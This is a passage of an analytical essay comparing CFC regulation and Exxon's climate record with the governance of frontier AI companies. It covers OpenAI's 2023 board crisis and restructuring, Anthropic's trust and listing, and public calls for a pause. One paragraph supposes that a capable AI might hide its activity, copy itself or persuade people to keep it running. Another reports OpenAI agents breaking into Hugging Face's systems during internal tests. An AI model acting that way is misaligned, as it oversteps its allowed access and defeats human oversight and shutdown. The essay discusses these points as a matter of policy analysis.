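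The producers resisted, putting $3 million to $5 million into research and asking Congress to wait two or three years for the results. A DuPont spokesman said that CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and provided jobs for over 200,000 Americans. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts that a senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel the theory was "purely speculative". But DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

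Consumers acted before the federal government. Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in them. Sunstein points out that skin cancer was easy to picture and that people could give up spray cans without much hardship. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential aerosols, and US aerosol production fell by nearly 95%. European governments refused to follow. Britain was especially reluctant, since it exported CFCs and was home to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the global market because the US acted alone.

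Pressure on CFC makers eased in the early 1980s. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957, a larger and faster loss than anyone had predicted. Researchers disagreed about whether industrial chlorine had caused it, but the ozone hole frightened the public in a way that a gradual decline never had.

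In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs. Within the Reagan administration, the EPA favoured deep cuts but the budget office was sceptical. They remained divided until a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits would far outweigh the costs. In September 1987 negotiators in Montreal agreed to halve CFCs by 1998, a compromise between the 95% cut the Americans had proposed and the freeze the Europeans wanted. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years and financial help, and threatened trade sanctions against countries that did not comply.

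Sunstein reproduces the EPA's estimates from the economist Scott Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft* (2005). The monetary figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only the United States.

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| The US carries out the protocol alone | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
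| All parties carry it out | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Even if it had acted alone, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer, which the EPA expected to kill more than five million Americans by 2165 without controls on CFCs. Sunstein grants that the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. But even if it had overstated the benefits of acting alone fiftyfold, the true benefits would still have exceeded the costs.

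The United States therefore had reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. But it could not have saved the ozone layer by itself, even though it accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the 1970s. Developing countries would have used more and more CFCs, and by 2100 cuts by the United States alone would have reduced the ozone loss only from 50% to 49%.

In March 1988 a scientific panel that NASA had set up found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already thinned by 1.7% to 3%. Within a week DuPont decided to stop all its CFC production. Two years later, in London, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000.

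The ozone layer is still recovering, because some CFCs last for a century or more. The Antarctic hole of 2026 was the largest in a decade and the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, NOAA (2026), attributed the greater loss to weather and described the long-term recovery as on track. The hole reached 10.5 million square miles, and Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it could have been one to two million square miles larger with as much of these chemicals in the air as in 2000. If current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by 2040, according to the WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), but over Antarctica only around 2066,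 79 years after the treaty.

### Whether DuPont led or followed

DuPont said that it had followed the science. Richard Heckert, then its chairman, recalled that the company did not hesitate once hard evidence appeared, and another official told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision. Some evidence supports this account. In June 1986 two company scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began calculating the effects of continued growth in CFC production, and they found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice to hold production at existing levels.

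Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to profit and to the threat of regulation. The two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, partly because the aerosol ban had left American factories with more capacity than they needed. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Developing them would take hundreds of millions of dollars and advanced chemical engineering, so few rivals could make them. But customers would not pay such prices while cheap CFCs were on sale, and only governments could take those off the market. Steed also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted, and DuPont preferred a slower, international timetable.

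Others at the time doubted that DuPont was being public-spirited. European producers feared that it had made a breakthrough with substitutes, and an ICI manager saw nothing new in the 1988 announcement, since it had long been clear that these CFCs would disappear. Sunstein finds the reasons for DuPont's 1986 change of position unclear, but thinks that concern for its reputation probably played a part. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes DuPont and ICI as important influences on what their governments sought in the negotiations.

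The timing suggests that regulation mattered a great deal. DuPont dropped its work on substitutes when the threat of new rules faded, and began to support limits when the threat returned. It also fought limits on HCFCs, replacement chemicals that do less damage to ozone, which it hoped would meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs. It had a reasonable argument, because a shortage of replacements could have kept customers using CFCs for longer, but it again had a commercial interest in the outcome.

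DuPont seems to have responded to the prospect of regulation, then led its industry towards a treaty that suited the company. It gained a reason to stop making CFCs when laws and consumers had made them less profitable and a treaty was expected to create a market for substitutes. People who dispute DuPont's motives hardly mention its executives' own risk of skin cancer. The shared-interest and public-authority premises were not independent here, because public authority created much of the shared interest.

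### What Exxon's scientists projected and what the company said

Oil companies also had scientists who understood the danger early. In 2015 journalists uncovered internal memos showing that Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could warm the planet, with "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared the temperature projections that the company's scientists had reported over several decades with what later happened. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test, and on average they implied warming of 0.20°C per decade.

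That was at least as good as the work of independent academic and government modellers. A 2023 conference summary of the study adds that Exxon's scientists correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age, predicted when human-caused warming would become detectable, and reasonably estimated how much carbon people could emit while keeping warming below 2°C. It concludes that by the 1980s the company knew how much warming its products were likely to cause. The largest trade association of the US oil and gas industry had also known of the risk since at least the 1950s, and the coal industry since at least the 1960s.

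In *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, Supran said that the company had publicly exaggerated uncertainties, criticised climate models, promoted a myth of global cooling and pretended not to know when, or whether, human-caused warming would be measurable. ExxonMobil says such accusations are false. The accuracy of the projections shows that the knowledge existed inside the company while it was telling others that the matter was in doubt, though it does not prove what each executive believed.

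Exxon's scientists were among the first to recognise the danger of fossil fuels, but the company kept selling oil. It also cast doubt on the science, which made the danger harder for everyone else to recognise. DuPont, too, had at first called the ozone theory speculative, but it later had substitutes for CFCs to sell.

Fossil fuels will add 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). That is 0.4% less than in 2025, partly because the conflict in Iran reduced oil use. But total emissions, including those from clearing forests and burning peat, will rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. At that rate, the world will in less than four years have emitted all the carbon dioxide it can without exceeding 1.5°C of warming.

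### Why the outcomes differed

Replacing CFCs was cheap for the people who used them. The chemicals made up so little of the price of a refrigerator that even a substitute costing several times as much barely changed that price. Some users found they didn't need CFCs at all. Electronics firms, for instance, began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, before DuPont could sell them a new solvent. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply most of the world's energy, and for decades nothing could replace them at a similar price. If cheap substitutes explain the difference between the two industries, fossil emissions should level off as alternatives improve, and this seems to be happening. Solar and wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand. Total carbon dioxide emissions have grown by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared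 with 1.7% in the decade before.

The number of producers also mattered. Fewer than half a dozen major companies made most CFCs, and DuPont could hope that its largest rivals would profit from the change as well. If Exxon had stopped drilling in 1985, other companies and state-owned producers could have sold much of the oil it left in the ground. Exxon controlled only its own production, just as an AI company that pauses alone controls only its own development.

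Governments also faced different incentives. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set limits on greenhouse gases, but influential analyses suggested that the United States would pay far more than it gained, even if every party complied. China had no obligations under the treaty, and the US Senate had opposed such an agreement by 95 votes to none. Sunstein argues that perceived national interest explains the opposite American reactions to the Montreal and Kyoto protocols better than a general dislike of environmental treaties, since Europe was cautious about ozone and keen on climate action. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) concludes that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but that trade restrictions strong enough to do this may lack credibility and legitimacy. Sanctions were easier to threaten under the Montreal Protocol because compliance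 cost countries little.

Public pressure succeeded against aerosols partly because people could easily make a difference by giving up spray deodorant, whereas most people cannot stop heating their homes. Scientific uncertainty did not prevent a treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator at Montreal, told a Senate committee that governments had accepted substantial costs to prevent dangers that rested on "scientific theories rather than on proven facts" (Benedick, 2005). Scientists confirmed only after governments had signed the treaty, though very soon after, that chlorine caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

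Within each case, nearly every factor favored the same outcome, so we cannot tell from two cases how much each one contributed. Cheap substitutes were probably the most important factor, because they made several of the other conditions easier to meet. They made a treaty less expensive, gave producers a reason to accept it, and let consumers take part without giving up much.

### Who "humanity" is in the history of climate change

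Historians and social scientists have already argued over whether "humanity" is the right name for whoever causes a global danger. Many writers call the present age the Anthropocene, meaning a period in which humans shape the whole planet. The usual account traces the use of coal and oil back to our ancestors' control of fire. Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind*, object that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor upholds it. British mill owners, rather than humanity as a whole, chose steam engines in the nineteenth century. Malm and Hornborg also cite estimates that early in this century the richest 7% of people produced half of all carbon dioxide emissions, while the poorest 45% produced only 7%.

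Malm and Hornborg argue that the "species" story discourages action, because if burning fuel is simply what humans do, nobody in particular has to stop. They criticize, among others, the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, who wrote in *The Climate of History* (2009) that the climate crisis offers "no lifeboats" for the rich and privileged. They reply that the rich do have lifeboats, and compare Black and white neighbourhoods of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, and rising seas in Bangladesh and the Netherlands.

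Chakrabarty answered criticism of this kind in *Climate and Capital* (2014) by imagining a world with as many people as ours and the same reliance on cheap fossil fuels, but with wealth shared fairly. That world would be more just, but its climate would be worse, because billions of people who now use little energy would use more. The danger therefore comes from the total amount of fuel people burn, although inequality explains who produced most of the emissions.

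The two sides are partly answering different questions. Malm and Hornborg are better on who decided, and their point applies to AI too, since humanity as a whole voted for neither steam engines nor frontier models. Chakrabarty is right that changing who benefits does not by itself remove a physical danger. A misaligned system would be no safer if everyone owned shares in it, and sharing the profits might even make the public willing to accept more risk. Their disagreement over whether there are lifeboats for the rich is also a disagreement about the shared-interest premise. On climate change, Malm and Hornborg have the better evidence so far, since the rich can buy sea walls, air conditioning and houses on higher ground.

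### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Even the owners of AI could not escape an extinction. An oil executive in 1985 could expect to die of old age before the worst of the warming, whereas the head of an AI company who fears a catastrophe within ten years has to fear for their own life and their children's. To that extent, restraint should be easier to achieve for AI than it was for oil. But that fear would not restrain them from creating dangers they could escape or profit from. A sudden AI disaster might also leave no time to respond, whereas the ozone hole opened over a nearly uninhabited continent and left decades to act.

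AI also lacks a replacement that would be as profitable for its builders. Refrigerators keep food just as cold with substitutes for CFCs, and DuPont expected to earn more from the substitutes than from CFCs. Narrower AI systems can forecast storms or help to find drugs, and they may be enough for some purposes, but they would not let investors capture as much of what employers now pay in wages. An AI company might gain an advantage from safety rules that only the richest developers could afford to meet, but it would then be protecting its existing product instead of switching to a different one.

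CFCs were easier to monitor, too. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of them in the air with an instrument he had invented, and DuPont helped to set up a reliable system for reporting how much the industry produced. Training a new AI model for internal use leaves no comparable trace. Outsiders can find data centres because they are large and use a great deal of power, but they can't tell from the buildings or the electricity bills what a model can do.

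A more basic difference is that a gas cannot resist a ban, while a sufficiently capable AI system with aims of its own might hide what it was doing, copy itself or persuade people to leave it running. Businesses and governments that had come to depend on it would also object to losing it, as they do with oil. Once factories stopped making CFCs, those already in the air slowly broke down, but the files that make up an AI model do not decay, and anyone who has a copy can run it again. CFCs became no better at evading controls in the thirteen years between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol, whereas AI systems could become much better at it over a similar delay.

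## OpenAI's board and the question of who controls one company

A company's directors, executives, staff and investors may want different things. People who say that a few companies could stop building frontier AI usually imagine a decision like DuPont's in 1988, when its managers took less than a week to decide to stop making CFCs and the company carried the decision out. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

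### A board meant to represent humanity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Four years later it created a company under the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission. It called the new form a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, set at 100 times their investment for the first round, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, so investors still had plenty to gain from growth.

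The nonprofit's board controlled the company, could dismiss its chief executive, and would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. A majority of directors could add or remove board members. *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, described the board as "answerable only to itself". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the mission came before their returns. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* notes that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on the board.

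Humanity had no say in choosing the OpenAI directors who were meant to represent it. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI planned to let "wide swaths of the world" elect a governance board. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an angry opinion piece, contrasts this plan with today's board, which is mostly business leaders. In November 2023 the directors were Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

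The law gives humanity a representative of sorts. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Only voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect the attorney general.

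### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) listed three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, who later returned and became chief scientist.

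On Saturday investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal was a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial or safety practices.

On Sunday Altman came to the office for talks. Murati supported his return, although the board had just given her his job. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there.

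By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of OpenAI's founding documents, since the nonprofit's duty was to humanity and not to the survival of the company, but it was unlikely to persuade the employees.

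Shear, too, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence against Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account of the upheaval. On Tuesday night the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of the software executive Bret Taylor, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Altman accepted an investigation and gave up his board seat until March 2024, after the investigators had reported.

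The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. For many employees, this was the first chance to sell their shares in the private company for a large sum, and the sale depended on OpenAI remaining a worthwhile investment.

The board's stated reason for dismissing Altman was his lack of candour, not AI risk. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, published in August 2024, linked the dismissal to safety concerns, and Toner said that year that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. But the law firm that investigated found a breakdown of trust and concluded that the decision was not caused by worries about product safety or the pace of development. Shear also denied that it arose from any specific disagreement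 about safety. The events of November 2023 therefore test whether directors with formal control can enforce a decision against people who expect to gain from the company's success, but not whether people at an AI company would recognise a danger and stop.

### Whether money or mistakes defeated the board

The obvious interpretation is that financial interests decided the outcome. The three independent directors held no shares in OpenAI, while the staff and investors who opposed the dismissal had billions of dollars at stake. Everyone who had accepted the terms in the purple boxes had agreed that the mission might cost them their returns. When the directors responsible for the mission made a decision that threatened those returns, nearly all the staff demanded that they resign.

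However, the signatures don't show why employees signed. Some were loyal to Altman. Others may have thought that OpenAI was more careful than its rivals and that its collapse would be bad for safety, or may have signed because everyone around them had.

The board also handled the dismissal badly. It gave the public one vague sentence of explanation and failed to satisfy even the chief executive it chose to replace Altman. Two of the people it most needed, Murati and Sutskever, changed sides within days. The law firm found that the directors had acted within their authority and had not expected to destabilise the company, but that they had acted in haste, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. Toner later defended the secrecy by saying that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had known. That may be true, but it does not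 explain why the board said so little afterwards.

Better preparation would have helped the board and might have kept Murati and much of the staff on its side. But staff who still disagreed could have left for Microsoft, which had the computers, a licence to OpenAI's technology and the money to hire them all. If the directors had refused to give way, they would have kept legal control of OpenAI while most of its research continued at Microsoft, under a board with no special duty to humanity. A board that wants to halt dangerous work therefore has to persuade most of the people doing it, or someone has to stop rivals from hiring them. The directors could do neither in November 2023, and we cannot tell from one episode whether a strong public case would have been enough.

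Staff who worried about safety had much less leverage when they left. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had gone by August 2024. He described the departures as people "individually giving up". Those who left included Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led a team on controlling future AI systems. OpenAI disbanded the team and continued developing AI.

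### What the attorneys general kept and what they let go

Investors wanted OpenAI to have a more conventional structure. The Fletcher School reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more traditional for-profit without profit caps. OpenAI explained in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors "need conventional equity" at this scale. According to the Delaware attorney general, Kathy Jennings, OpenAI's first restructuring proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Critics of the plan argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that the founders had given the nonprofit a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors.

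Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, then pressed the company to change its plan. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Such a company must pursue a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's at roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

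The caps on profits are gone, so if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders hoped for, the gains that would once have gone to the nonprofit will go to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings. The Foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. It therefore has its own financial reason to want the company to grow fast.

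The two attorneys general attached conditions meant to keep that motive out of safety decisions. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation appoints and can remove all of these directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the release meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is a Foundation director who may attend the company's board meetings but can't sit on its board. Delaware also required that, within a year, the Foundation have a second director who isn't on the company's board.

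Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, executives must meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine major changes. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. But it doesn't need approval from the attorney general, who would have to go to court to stop the change. The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of shares, and only the Foundation can decide to give up those shares.

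The wording on safety also leaves a gap, because the committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, but the strongest measure that either attorney general mentions is halting a release. A ban on release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, because they did so from the company's internal tests. It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run, which would depend on how broadly "mitigation measures" can be read.

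Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be overruling themselves if the Foundation opposed the company. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The closest it came was in November 2023, and that attempt failed.

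Even so, the attorneys general made OpenAI give up a plan that its investors wanted, which its directors had not managed to do. They did it using ordinary charity law and without the staff's consent. This is evidence for the public-authority premise, at least where a single company needs a state's approval. But they used that authority to protect a decision-making structure and did not restrain any development.

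### OpenAI's safety oversight in late 2026

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. According to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), he attends meetings of the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so he is the second separate director that Delaware had asked the Foundation to have. Altman is also one of the Foundation's eleven directors.

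In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control: 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A member of the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases has now publicly recognised the danger, which the 2023 directors did not do in their published reasons. A future dispute could therefore test recognition of the danger and formal control together. Christiano also wrote that acceptable safety would need domestic and international coordination, although one developer can slow its own work and share evidence about the risks. He asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

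Within a month the company was in a public dispute with its safety staff. OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press story on Scripps News, quotes Korbak as saying that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests" of the corporation.

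OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced in full. They wrote that an investigation had found clear violations of policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and said it was still finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

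Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has kept its evidence private, as employers usually do in such cases, and the researchers' account may be incomplete. An AI company has secrets to protect, including some that would be dangerous if the wrong people got them. But a company that can define a breach of trust and investigate it privately can also remove people who warn outsiders about a danger. The conditions set by the two attorneys general do not mention protection for staff who give such warnings.

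The three researchers addressed their letter to the board and its safety committee, among others. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts* reports that they feared the dismissals were chilling open discussion and that OpenAI might use them to justify ending its work with independent auditors. They also claimed that nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. In 2023, more than 700 people had signed a letter that reversed the board's decision within two days. Those signatories had threatened to resign and had somewhere to go together, whereas people who sign a petition for an industry-wide slowdown are only asking others to act.

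OpenAI may soon answer to many more investors. It has filed confidentially for a stock market listing and was valued at $852 billion at the time, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The listing is expected as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

### Anthropic's trust and its public listing

Anthropic's seven founders, who left OpenAI and started their company in 2021, tried to solve the same problem in another way. Their Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. It holds a single share that pays nothing and that the trustees cannot sell, so they have no financial stake in how well the company does. The share lets them elect and remove directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it does not let them dismiss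 the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They would have to choose directors who were willing to do it.

Reports differ on how many directors the trust controls. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) counts four of the seven. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* says the trust elects three directors alone and nominates a fourth, whom the company cannot appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control that committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of the board, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*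 (2026). The trust's formal power has thus helped a founder gain influence over the fourth seat, which the trust needs for a majority.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the company's board | Appoints and removes all directors | Elects three of seven, and a fourth with a committee's consent |
| Power to halt a release | Yes, through its safety committee | Only through the directors it elects |
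| Financial stake | 26% at the restructuring, plus a warrant | None |
| How it could lose control | Its own board gives up its special shares | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders dissolve it |

The rule for dissolving the trust protects it from outside investors and from any one founder, since a single founder can block its dissolution. The rule offers less protection if the founders are united. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold back an advanced model, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise the trust's rights. This is close to what happened at OpenAI, except that Anthropic's staff would have a legal procedure and would not need to threaten to leave.

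Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Buying them gives the public a share of the profits but no control of the company. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a company called Founder LLC, and all the ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of them can decide how it votes. Shareholders who want faster releases cannot outvote the founders. Anthropic has also warned investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission. But its directors must balance that mission against shareholders' interests, whereas OpenAI's directors must disregard profit when they consider safety.

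The listing is more likely to affect decisions through the founders and staff than through new shareholders' votes. NPR puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the employees' combined holdings at an estimated $232 billion, well over twice what all of OpenAI would have been worth in the 2023 share sale. If the trust's directors delayed a model and the share price fell by 10%, the employees would see a paper loss of about $23 billion within hours. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive, though each would still have about $4 billion left. They may also want a high share price because Anthropic needs to raise money for computing to keep up with its rivals.

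Being public does have one advantage for oversight, which is disclosure. Anthropic had to publish its voting arrangements in detail, and a listed American company must promptly disclose when directors leave. If a dispute between the trust and the founders changed the board, outsiders would learn of the change within days, though they might not learn the reason. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press, in a story La Nación carried as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that "the real test" will come if serving the public becomes costly.

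## California's vetoed AI safety bill and the public's calls for a halt

In a democracy, people outside the AI companies choose the officials who make the law, though not the companies' directors. The public-authority premise is that they can use this power to make builders stop. Enough of them would first have to recognise the danger well enough to be ready to act on it, and their officials would then have to compel the builders to stop. Petitions and opinion polls give some evidence of whether the public is ready, and a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 gives better evidence of whether officials would act.

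### Petitions for a pause and a prohibition

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer. The letter asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, and said that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Yet it addressed its request to those same leaders, the only people who could pause immediately. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

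The Future of Life Institute lists 31,810 signatures on the letter, including those of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and of Elon Musk. No laboratory paused, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian six months later that he had not expected any to, because competition had become so intense. He said many company leaders had told him privately that they wanted a pause but felt trapped. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months after the letter.

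The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, is shorter and stricter than the pause letter. It calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The buy-in condition would give the public a veto, whereas the pause letter would have left others to decide on the public's behalf.

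*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who agree on little else, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. The Future of Life Institute now lists 134,015 signatures. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reported that the laboratories had largely ignored the earlier letter, and they did not stop for this one either.

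### What Americans tell pollsters

The institute published a poll alongside the statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI". They read that such AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that proponents expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks.

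The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI at least until it was proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30% who said never and 34% who said only after confirmation. On a separate question, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development.

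Some of this agreement is weak. "Regulation like software" drew at least as much support as the pause, although most software reaches the market without anyone's permission. Many respondents must have backed both. Tegmark said the poll showed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure counts everyone except the 5% who wanted it "as quickly as possible", including the tenth or so who were happy to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes.

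Polls by organisations that were not promoting a petition have found similar unease. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in late September 2026. In that survey, 64% thought AI development in the United States was too fast, 8% too slow and about a quarter about right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast". Opinion seems to have changed very little over seven months of startling news about AI, since Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported in February that 63% answered "too fast" and 2% "too slow" to a similar question.

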